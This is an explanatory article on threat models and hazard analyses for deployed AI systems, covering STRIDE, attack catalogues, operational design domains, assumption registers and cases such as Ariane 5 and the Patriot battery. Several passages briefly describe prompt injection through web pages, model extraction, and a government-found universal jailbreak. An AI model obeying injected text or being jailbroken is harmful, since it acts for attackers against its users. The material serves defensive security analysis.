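# Incomplete threat models for deployed AI systems: missed attacker capabilities and safety assumptions tied to one use

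## What threat models and hazard analyses are

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect in a system, from whom, and what those attackers want, know and can do. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the conditions that could lead a system to cause harm in a particular use, along with their causes, their effects and the measures against them. Threat models come from security engineering and hazard analyses from safety engineering, and organisations that deploy AI systems now use both. A threat model may be incomplete because the people who wrote it overlooked something an attacker can do, and a hazard analysis may be incomplete because it depends on a condition that stops holding when the system is put to a new use.

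A designer who protects a car's software from intruders may never consider that an attacker can alter a road sign instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists stop signs that vision systems misread as speed limit signs among the well-known cases.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of a changed use, in which a business partner with legitimate access to a facial-recognition service builds a new front end on it and produces deepfakes. Whatever made the service acceptable for recognising faces does not apply to producing forged video.

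### The parts of a threat model

*Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's capabilities, goals and level of access. This description omits assets, the things worth protecting, which is where Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells engineers to start. An AI system's assets include databases and passwords, but also more abstract ones: users' safety, their trust in the answers, and the integrity of any actions the system takes. In Microsoft's experience, teams under-protect the abstract assets.

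The next part of a threat model, after the asset, is the attacker's goal. For predictive systems, which classify or forecast, Vassilev and colleagues sort goals by what the attack damages. An attacker may want to keep other people from getting timely service (an availability breakdown), make the system produce the outputs the attacker prefers (an integrity violation), or extract restricted information, including information about the model itself (a privacy compromise). For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add misuse, where the attacker tries to get past the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

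An attacker capability is something the analysts assume an attacker can do. Vassilev and colleagues list six for predictive systems. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs to the running model. An attacker may also have query access, meaning they can send inputs and receive outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction. It specifies whether an attacker who plants bad training examples can also choose their labels.

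An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capability, since a person may be able to read a model's parameters without being able to change them. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, and analysts assume it mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings. Every customer of a commercial AI service has black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and see outputs without seeing how the model works inside. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

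These labels describe the access an attacker starts with. Someone with only black-box access can collect enough outputs to recover a model's parameters or reproduce its behaviour, which is called model extraction. Tallam points out that the attacker can then study the copy to plan further attacks on the original. A threat model that assumes only black-box attackers may therefore be too optimistic unless it also covers what those attackers can learn by querying the model.

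In the road sign example, the asset is a correct reading of the sign, and the attacker's goal is an integrity violation. The attacker's capability is control over the input, which takes some paint or tape and a few minutes at the roadside. A careful threat model would also include how much the attacker knows about the vision system. If the designers had listed only people who can reach the car's software, their threat model would omit the altered sign even if every line in it were accurate.

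### Hazards, threats and risk

Writing about AI often uses "hazard", "threat" and "risk" interchangeably. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) returns to the definitions used in the fields these terms come from. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm to health, life, property or the environment. A threat is a narrower concept from security, an undesirable event that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Risk combines the severity of a hazard's harm with its probability.

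A threat can cause a hazard. If someone alters a stop sign, the alteration is the threat, and the hazard is a self-driving car approaching the junction with a vision system that fails to detect the sign. The harm would be a collision, and the risk depends on how severe and how likely that collision is. Mud, low sun or an overgrown branch could produce the same hazard without an attacker. An analyst who considers only attackers will miss these causes, and one who considers only weather and wear will misjudge the probability of a collision, because an attacker might deliberately choose the busiest junction.

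Engineers have traditionally ranked risks by multiplying severity by probability. Microsoft advises against this for very large deployments, where failures that are rare per interaction may still happen thousands of times a day. A service with two billion daily interactions, for example, will see a one-in-a-million failure about 2,000 times a day. Stating the probability per day would address this part of the objection. Microsoft's stronger objection is that people can treat a low probability as a reason to stop examining a severe outcome. It recommends using severity to decide which risks get attention and likelihood to decide how to respond, with human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

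Security means protecting a system from its environment, while safety means preventing the system from harming that environment. Khlaaf therefore argues that threat modelling, which is meant to defend a system, may be poorly suited to finding the harms the system itself causes. Tallam puts security first, arguing that an attacker who can manipulate a system can undo any of its safety measures.

The road sign case supports Tallam, because an attack on the input endangers everyone at the junction. The deepfake case supports Khlaaf, because the facial-recognition service is intact and working as instructed, yet the people in the forged videos are harmed. Tallam's account of AI safety includes making sure that a system operates as intended, but Khlaaf objects to equating safety with intended operation, because a system can do harm by meeting its specification. Khlaaf's position matters more for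 a hazard analysis, because a team that looks only for malfunctions assumes that correct operation is harmless.

In practice, threat models and hazard analyses can overlap. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling also covers accidental misuse, such as users trusting the output too much, so a document called a threat model may contain a fair amount of safety analysis.

### The system around the model

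A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A deployed system includes the model, its data sources, tools and interface, its users, and the staff who run it or act on its answers. Two systems built on the same model can need very different threat models. For example, an attacker who misleads an assistant that only drafts emails gets a bad draft, which a person may notice, but if the assistant can also send emails, the attacker can get the bad email sent.

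Testing the model alone therefore answers only part of the question. According to Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, failures often occur where components join, more than inside any single component. Microsoft asks teams to map how the system assembles its prompts, what it keeps in memory, which tools it can call, what outside data it takes in and where a human has to approve an action. It adds that the map should show the system as it actually operates, since design documents tend to describe a simpler one.

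The usual form for such a map is a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* gives it five kinds of element:

- a process, which receives, changes or redirects data
- a data store, which keeps data for a short or long time
- an external entity, such as a user or another company's service, which lies outside the owner's direct control
- a data flow, which is the movement of data between any of these
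- a trust boundary, which marks where data passes between zones that deserve different amounts of trust

For example, an assistant might answer employees' questions from company files and the web, and also edit files. The employees and the websites are external entities. The files are in a data store. One process combines the question and the relevant passages into a prompt, and another, the model, produces the answer. A trust boundary separates the websites from everything else.

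In conventional software that last boundary is fairly easy to reason about, because a program handles outside text as data. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, so an arrow labeled "web page" may carry an instruction that the model then follows. Planting such an instruction is called prompt injection. The diagram still helps by showing where untrusted text enters, but each such arrow needs closer scrutiny than it would in an ordinary program.

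Once the diagram exists, the analyst asks what could go wrong at each element. STRIDE is a checklist for this step, named for the initials of its six categories of threat. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs each category with the security property that should prevent it. The last column of the table applies the categories to the assistant just described.

| Category | Meaning | Property at stake | Example |
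|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | An outsider logs in as an employee |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | A contractor alters a stored price list, and the assistant repeats the false prices |
| Repudiation | Denying an action one has taken | Non-repudiation | An employee denies asking for an edit, and no log links the request to anyone |
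| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone who may not see it | Confidentiality | An answer quotes a salary file to a colleague who has no right to open it |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | A flood of very long questions stalls the assistant |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | Authorization | Text on a web page gets the assistant to edit files for a stranger |

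STRIDE predates attacks on machine learning systems, and some of them fit it awkwardly. Marshall and colleagues describe inputs crafted to mislead a classifier as a breach of input integrity that need not involve elevation of privilege, yet they give remote elevation of privilege as the nearest traditional parallel for the targeted version. The deepfake partner fits no STRIDE category, because that partner has logged in honestly, holds valid permissions, changes no stored data and overloads nothing. All six security properties could hold while the harm still occurs, which is a good reason not to treat a completed STRIDE table as a safety assessment.

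### Catalogues of attacks on AI

Analysts do not have to think up every attack themselves. Three public catalogues are in wide use:

- The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose current edition dates from March 2025, defines and classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.
- MITRE ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, with mitigations and case studies; according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, it now has a new release every month.
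- The Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, which the security community OWASP (2026) published in August, ranks the most critical risks to applications built on large language models.

OWASP keeps a separate list for agents, which are systems that take actions with little supervision. For the 2026 ranking, OWASP weighed its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. SC Media reported that prompt injection ranked first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and then "excessive agency", where a system has more permissions or autonomy than it needs.

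None of the three is complete. Vassilev and colleagues present their NIST taxonomy as a starting point drawn from a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and mid-2024, and they leave ordinary cyberattacks to other taxonomies. A team that works only from the NIST document will therefore find no guidance on attackers who steal the server password.

### Unlisted capabilities and unexamined conditions

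An analysis can be incomplete because it omits something an attacker can do. Catalogues of attack techniques are only a partial remedy, because they can be incomplete too. Cunningham and Dotter report that a single phase of work with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. Any team that had copied its attack list from the older version was missing all of them. MITRE (2026) also studied attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that completes tasks without continuous human oversight, to work out which techniques the attackers depended on. Studying attacks is a sound way to learn, but it starts only after somebody has been attacked.

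Entries can also disappear. OWASP's 2025 edition dropped model theft, and the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories in a different order, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The index of the NIST taxonomy lists model extraction under predictive AI but not under generative AI. A team building a product on a language model could reasonably consult the OWASP list and the generative half of the NIST index and find no heading for this attack in either, although it is no harder to carry out than before.

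Another kind of gap is an unexamined condition, something the analysis depends on but everybody took for granted, such as that only employees can reach the tool, or that a trained clerk reads each answer before anyone acts on it. No public catalogue can supply these conditions because they are specific to one deployment, so the analysts have to find them in their own reasoning. Microsoft's *Threat Model Analysis*, older guidance for conventional software, calls for a description of each expected use and its restrictions, and a list of the assumptions about other components that each component relies on. Khlaaf goes further and wants the assessors of an AI system to define its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which its designers expect it to work properly. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without one, because the model has too many possible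 applications, each with its own risks.

The two gaps often occur together. Suppose a company assesses an internal assistant and leaves hostile outsiders off the list of attackers because only staff can query it. A year later, the company opens the same assistant to customers. Anyone with an account now has black-box access, even though the model and attackers' skills have not changed. Checking each entry on the old list will not reveal the problem, because the entries are still accurate. The reason for excluding outsiders no longer holds, but the company can check that reason only if somebody wrote it down.

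## Stating the intended use and the conditions safety depends on

The company that opened its internal assistant to customers relied on a safety claim made for a different use. Analysts can guard against this by defining the safety claim before they list any attackers or hazards. They first write down the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which they are assessing the system, and then the conditions that must hold for the claim to be true.

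### Operational design domains in cars and aircraft

The car industry developed the operational design domain for automated driving. Khlaaf explains that one is needed because a car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not do so on city streets or in a storm. Testers can check the claim that a car is safe on highways in clear weather, but not the claim that it is simply "safe". Stating the conditions also lets the owner know when the claim stops applying.

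*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to aircraft. It describes a domain as a set of parameters, each with a range of permitted values. Some parameters concern the environment, such as wind or the blur in a camera image. Others concern the aircraft's operation, such as altitude and speed, or its health, such as whether the system should keep working after a sensor fails.

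One worked example is a machine learning component for takeoff. Its domain, the range of conditions it is meant to operate in, covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in operation. The designers in the example also have too little takeoff data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level, and the software around it has to handle lower ones. A model's domain can therefore be narrower than the domain of the system that contains it.

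A list of parameters can also be too short. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that falls within every stated range but that the designers would have excluded if they had thought of one more parameter. Suppose a company specifies the language and topics of a customer service chatbot but not the age of its users. A ten-year-old's question in English about a refund is then inside the domain, even if nobody considered how the chatbot should talk to children.

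Writing a domain by hand gets harder as systems get more complex. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) argues for deriving it from data instead, which can capture dependencies between parameters that experts overlook. This may work well for physical conditions, but it seems less suitable for deciding who should use a system, because usage data records both approved and unapproved use. If customers already use a tool meant for staff, a domain derived from its logs will include them.

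Permission can also be part of the domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, gives the example of a robot that can steer through a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. Under the paper's scheme, acting outside the domain voids the safety guarantees that depend on it, however capable the robot is.

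### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf's 2023 proposal describes a system's domain using five categories meant for AI systems in general, in place of road layouts and weather, which are of little use for a chatbot or a medical classifier. She asks assessors to work through all five, even those where they expect no risk, and to look for hazards that arise from combinations of them.

The first category is the application. Khlaaf lists 17 sample fields, from health and law to marketing, and wants a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same hazard can have different causes and consequences in each field. An invented citation might lower a student's mark on a school essay, but in a court filing it could damage someone's case. The analyst has to name the task and the field precisely enough for a colleague to recognise when a use is different.

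The "users and agents" category includes the people who operate the system, the people it is used to judge, the people whose data went into it, its owners, and the workers who label its training data. It also includes the "human in the loop", for whom Khlaaf borrows nine possible roles from legal scholarship. A reviewer might be there to correct errors, to slow the process down, or to be accountable for the result. An analyst who writes only "a person reviews each output" leaves the role unspecified, and a reviewer who is there to be accountable may have no time to find errors.

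Under "vector", the analyst records the parts of the system that could lead to harm, including sensors, training and input data, the model, the surrounding software, the interface, and the way staff deploy and maintain the system. In one of Khlaaf's sample hazards, a self-driving car's planning software makes a calculation error and produces "not a number" instead of a speed limit, and the car then accelerates uncontrollably. A team that examined only the training data would miss this error.

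Protected characteristics, such as age, disability, language and race, have their own category because most of the harms researchers have identified from machine learning fall disproportionately on protected groups. The analyst has to state which groups the system will affect, and should also state whether the training and test data represent them. Khlaaf gives the example of a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data does not properly represent some groups.

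The last category, assets, covers computing power, data, tools, money, equipment and staff. For each one, the analyst considers what would happen if it were leaked, altered or made unavailable. Staff can also be harmed. In another of Khlaaf's sample entries, a worker labelling training data must read material promoting hate crimes against people of the worker's own gender identity, and may suffer lasting psychological harm.

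These categories are less exact than an operational design domain for a car or an aircraft, because topics such as "race" and "money" don't set limits beyond which the system stops working properly. Khlaaf's list is better understood as a set of prompts for finding hazards, which she then ranks by severity and frequency. To turn the list into a domain, the analyst has to add ranges of the kind Kaakai and colleagues use. For example, the entry for "language" might be "English and Spanish, in messages of up to 500 words".

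### Whether a model can be assessed without a use

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without a stated use. She compares this to type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Regulators have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose, and she thinks it would be unproductive to insist on solving that problem for AI before assessing any single use.

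The analogy is good, but it does not rule out assessing components separately. US aviation rules also provide type certificates for engines and propellers, each with its own operating limits. An engine's certificate does not make an aircraft airworthy, but the aircraft's designers can rely on it. Something similar could be true of a well-tested model.

A deployer can also narrow a general model's use by limiting its tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broad tools such as a command line and internet access, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks require. Removing tools enforces a stated use better than a sentence in the documentation does, and leaves the analyst fewer hazards to consider.

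Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion to Khlaaf's in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that the text of a phishing email is ordinary and might just mention a deadline and include a request to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the email never receives, so the model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

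They restrict this argument mostly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They also make exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nudity. This concession means that a safeguard in the model can be justified even when the model lacks context, provided that refusing the harmless requests does little harm.

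The phishing argument also depends on how much of the attack is in the model's context. An agent that both builds the fake login page and sends the messages has most of the evidence in its context, so training it to refuse is more realistic than training a chatbot that writes one email to do so. An attacker could respond by splitting the job between several sessions or models, which would bring back the original problem.

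The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* presents the case for safeguards in the model and describes many of the objections as compelling. Supporters argue that measures taken during training or before release reduce risk in all later uses, and that the developer is best placed to prevent outputs that are harmful in themselves. One could add that many small deployers will never carry out a hazard analysis, so the model's own safeguards may be the only ones. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes measures of both kinds that the Forum's members, who develop frontier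 models, use or are researching, and the known limitations of those measures.

Even a claim about a model needs stated conditions. *AI as systems not just models* points out that a model produces nothing without a prompt and a configuration, so every test is a test of some system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports a case where this mattered. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration. Its test results therefore described a different version from the one OpenAI released.

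The positions are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, Khlaaf's submission to a US government agency, recommends measuring a model's capabilities with application-specific tests before the risk assessment. She reasons that traditional risk assessment relies on knowing how a system can fail, which nobody yet fully understands for language models. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to give early warning of what attackers could do with new models. *AI as Normal Technology*, their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes checking powerful models for deception as a standard part of safety evaluation. All three see value in testing models but object to treating a pass as sufficient for deployment.

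The remaining disagreement is over what a developer should do before releasing a general model. Khlaaf's method suits a hospital or a bank, which knows what it wants the system for. A developer selling access to the public has to decide on release without knowing most of the uses, and much of the evidence available then comes from tests of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of holding models back. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restrictions may help in the short run but that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. On either view, though, an organisation deploying a system for a known purpose should state that use and treat the developer's test results as evidence about one component.

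People will not always keep to the stated use. The Knight Institute's essay on risk governance notes that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even where a contract forbids it. A statement of intended use should therefore also list the departures that analysts can foresee. If safety depends on people avoiding any of these departures, the analysts should record that assumption too.

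### Assumptions in 96 threat models

Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, studied how people record assumptions when asked to. They collected 96 threat models of the same system, an online service that produces documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, online banking or post. Master's students wrote 91 of the models and security experts wrote five. Participants had two and a half hours, worked on paper from the same data flow diagram, and considered four of the six STRIDE categories, leaving out denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each participant listed assumptions on a separate sheet, for a total of 640. Two experts classified these independently, then discussed their disagreements.

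About 59% of the assumptions excluded threats from the analysis. For example, "Encryption keys are stored safely" removes every threat that begins with a stolen key. However, only about 30% stated their effect on the threat model. Most were bare conditions, such as "passwords are encrypted", with no reason given for including them, and in 14 cases the researchers could not work out the reason.

Only around 9% of the assumptions referred to an attacker's goals, incentives or capabilities, and more than half of those did so implicitly. One participant wrote that employees were trained in password management and therefore all had strong passwords that nobody could guess. This is a claim about what attackers can do, although it is worded as a fact about staff.

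Van Landuyt and Joosen also looked for clearly implausible assumptions. They found 39 among the students' 602 and one among the experts' 38. A quarter of the students had made at least one. A typical one was that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports show who has received and read a document.

The study covered only one system, most participants were students, and a short deadline may have encouraged them to rule threats out. Five experts are too few for a proper comparison, but 74% of their assumptions excluded threats, so there is no sign that experience stops people from making such assumptions. The study also did not measure how often a false assumption leads to a successful attack. Its main recommendation, to record both the condition and the threats it excludes, is still sensible because it lets analysts know which threats to reconsider if the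 condition turns out to be false.

### A format for the assumption register

An assumption register lists the conditions a safety claim depends on, with the evidence, owner and check for each. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe an earlier template by the security engineer Adam Shostack that records the impact if an assumption is wrong, whom to ask about it and who is following up. The format below also has a field for the permitted range, because a condition without limits is hard to check.

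The hazard analysis for the assistant that answers employees' questions from company files might include the assumption "users are trained staff". This assumption combines at least two conditions. The first is that only employees can log in, which is why hostile outsiders are left off the list of attackers. The second is that employees know how to check an answer, which is the reason to expect that a wrong price is unlikely to reach a customer. Each condition should have its own entry because they can fail separately and need different checks. The table shows an entry for the second, with invented figures.

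| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | One statement that is either true or false, and what the analysis leaves out or downgrades because of it | Every account holder has passed the test on checking prices. The analysis therefore rates a wrong price reaching a customer as unlikely |
| Permitted range | How far the condition can vary before the safety claim stops holding | Passed within the last 12 months, with no exemption for temporary staff |
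| Evidence | Why the team believes the condition holds and has the expected effect | Training records match the account list; in a trial, staff who had passed caught 47 of 50 planted errors |
| Owner | A named person with the authority to act | The head of sales operations |
| Check | How someone will find out that the condition has failed, and how often they will look | Compare accounts with training records every week; repeat the trial every quarter |
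| If it fails | What happens at once, and which part of the analysis to redo | Suspend accounts without a valid pass; if staff catch fewer than 45 errors, block price questions and reassess the hazard |

The evidence field includes both training records and a trial. The training records show only that people passed a test, but the safety claim depends on whether they then notice wrong prices, which the trial measures directly. If the team had recorded only attendance, the entry would be easy to check but might be useless as evidence for the safety claim.

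With this entry in place, if the assistant were opened to customers, the weekly comparison would flag every new account because customers have not passed the test. The entry also shows which hazard would need to be reassessed. The separate entry on who can log in would no longer hold either, so hostile outsiders would have to go back on the list of attackers.

A full register takes work, and Khlaaf considers the processes used for safety-critical systems too rigorous for less critical AI applications. A small team could begin with the assumptions that exclude a severe hazard or a whole group of attackers. It might also show the list to outsiders so they can challenge it. SecureDrop, an open-source system that lets whistleblowers send documents to news organisations, lists the key assumptions behind its security and privacy in its public documentation.

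## Why safety claims fail when a system is put to a new use

A safety claim can fail in a new use even if nobody changes the model. The system may receive different inputs from different users, its mistakes may do more harm, people may check its outputs less before acting on them, and attackers may have more to gain. Sometimes a team also changes the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on the team's own data) or connecting it to tools. Either step can weaken safeguards that the original assessment relied on.

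### Expected harm in a use

The average harm a system does per input in a given use is a sum over the kinds of input it receives there:

$$H = \sum_x f(x)\,p(x)\,h(x)$$

Here f(x) is the share of inputs of kind x, p(x) is the probability that the system fails on such an input, and h(x) is the average harm when it does. "Failure" means any harmful output, including one that meets the specification, as in the deepfake example.

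Suppose a model fails on 1% of common inputs and 20% of a rarer kind. In its original use, 1% of inputs are the rarer kind, so the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0119, or 1.19%. In a new use, 30% of inputs are that kind, and the rate becomes 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.067, or 6.7%. Failures are 5.6 times as frequent. If each one also does 50 times as much harm, expected harm is about 280 times as high, even though the model hasn't changed.

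The original test would also give a poor estimate of the failure rate in the new use. A test of 1,000 inputs from the first use contains only about 10 rare ones. If the model fails on two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on rare inputs is about 3% to 56%. This uncertainty has little effect on the overall failure rate in the first use, which would still be between about 1.0% and 1.6%, but in the new use the overall rate could be between about 1.5% and 17%.

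The table applies the sum to the company that opened its internal assistant to customers.

| What changes | Term affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | f | Customers ask about refunds and discontinued products, which staff rarely did |
| Users | f and h | Customers can't tell a wrong price from a right one |
| Cost of errors | h | A wrong price leads to a dispute with a customer, where it used to waste a clerk's time |
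| Authority of outputs | h | No clerk reads the answer before someone acts on it |
| Attackers | f | Some people search for wording that produces a discount |
| Safeguards | p | The company fine-tunes the model on sales chats, and it refuses fewer harmful requests |

These changes multiply each other, so a new use that seems only a little different can be much more dangerous. The risk estimate is also only as accurate as its inputs. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5 in effect set one failure probability to zero without checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

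### Ariane 5 and the Patriot battery

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

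The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in flight than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had already stopped for the same reason, one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

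The calculation that failed aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it continued during the flight so that the crew could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need this feature. The Board presumed that the team kept it because changing software that had worked well on Ariane 4 seemed unwise.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. To limit the computer's workload, they protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, but they did not record this reasoning in the source code, and the Board found that outside reviewers could hardly have noticed the assumption. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the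 unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. Full-flight simulations used software stand-ins for the two units. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operational restrictions, which is close to an operational design domain.

In the Patriot case, running time and target speed changed. The US Army's Patriot air defence system was meant for Europe, where a battery would operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection, against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it from mostly permanent positions against Scud missiles, which fly at about Mach 5. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

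GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains why. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost some precision when it converted the count for use in calculations. The resulting error shifted the "range gate", the area the radar searches next for its target, in proportion to the target's speed and how long the system had been running.

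| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a battery had run for about 20 hours, the target fell outside the range gate. The Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours. Running for 100 hours instead of four makes the shift 25 times as large, and tracking a target at Mach 5 instead of Mach 2 makes it another 2.5 times as large. Together, the two changes increased the shift more than 60-fold.

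The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier, when Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials considered the data atypical because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long. They corrected the software but did not use the data to work out how long the system could run before the error made it ineffective. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

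The battery never engaged the Scud because its range gate was in the wrong place, though a correctly placed gate would not have guaranteed an interception. With a stated limit in hours, like the permitted range in an assumption register, the crew would have known when to restart the system. The two accidents don't show how often reuse fails, because reused software that works doesn't lead to an inquiry.

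### The same answers for more vulnerable users

In some new uses, the outputs stay the same and only the people receiving them change. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using questions based on Reddit posts. Professionals in each field wrote profiles of hypothetical clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with one of these profiles.

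For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For moderately vulnerable users, ratings fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For users with low vulnerability, the answers were rated 5 to 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, slightly cautious for them.

Users can only partly solve this problem by describing their situation. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without context. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those that users said they would mention, largely because the two lists overlapped.

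The judge was a language model, OpenAI's o3, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check its ratings against human experts' ratings. Details about debt and illness might lower the judge's rating because the profile sounds worrying, whether or not the advice would do more harm. The pattern held for all three models and both fields, but the same judge rated everything, so this consistency doesn't rule out a bias in the judge. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is much less certain.

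A debt charity that adopts a general chatbot should not rely on a safety rating for generic users, because many of its clients will resemble the people for whom that rating seems least reliable.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Hospitals provide more direct evidence because researchers can compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients. In 2018, the health record software company Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers often evaluate such models by their AUROC, the probability that a model scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

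Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three external studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at one large academic centre the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

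The second version, released in 2022, did better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so the results supported the company's claim on this measure. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, which may have helped.

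The alert threshold did not carry over as well. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Even with the right threshold for each site, 74% to 87% of flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. A model that ranks patients well everywhere can still need a separate safety assessment at each hospital, because staff respond to alerts, not rankings.

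### More authority for outputs, and the military dispute

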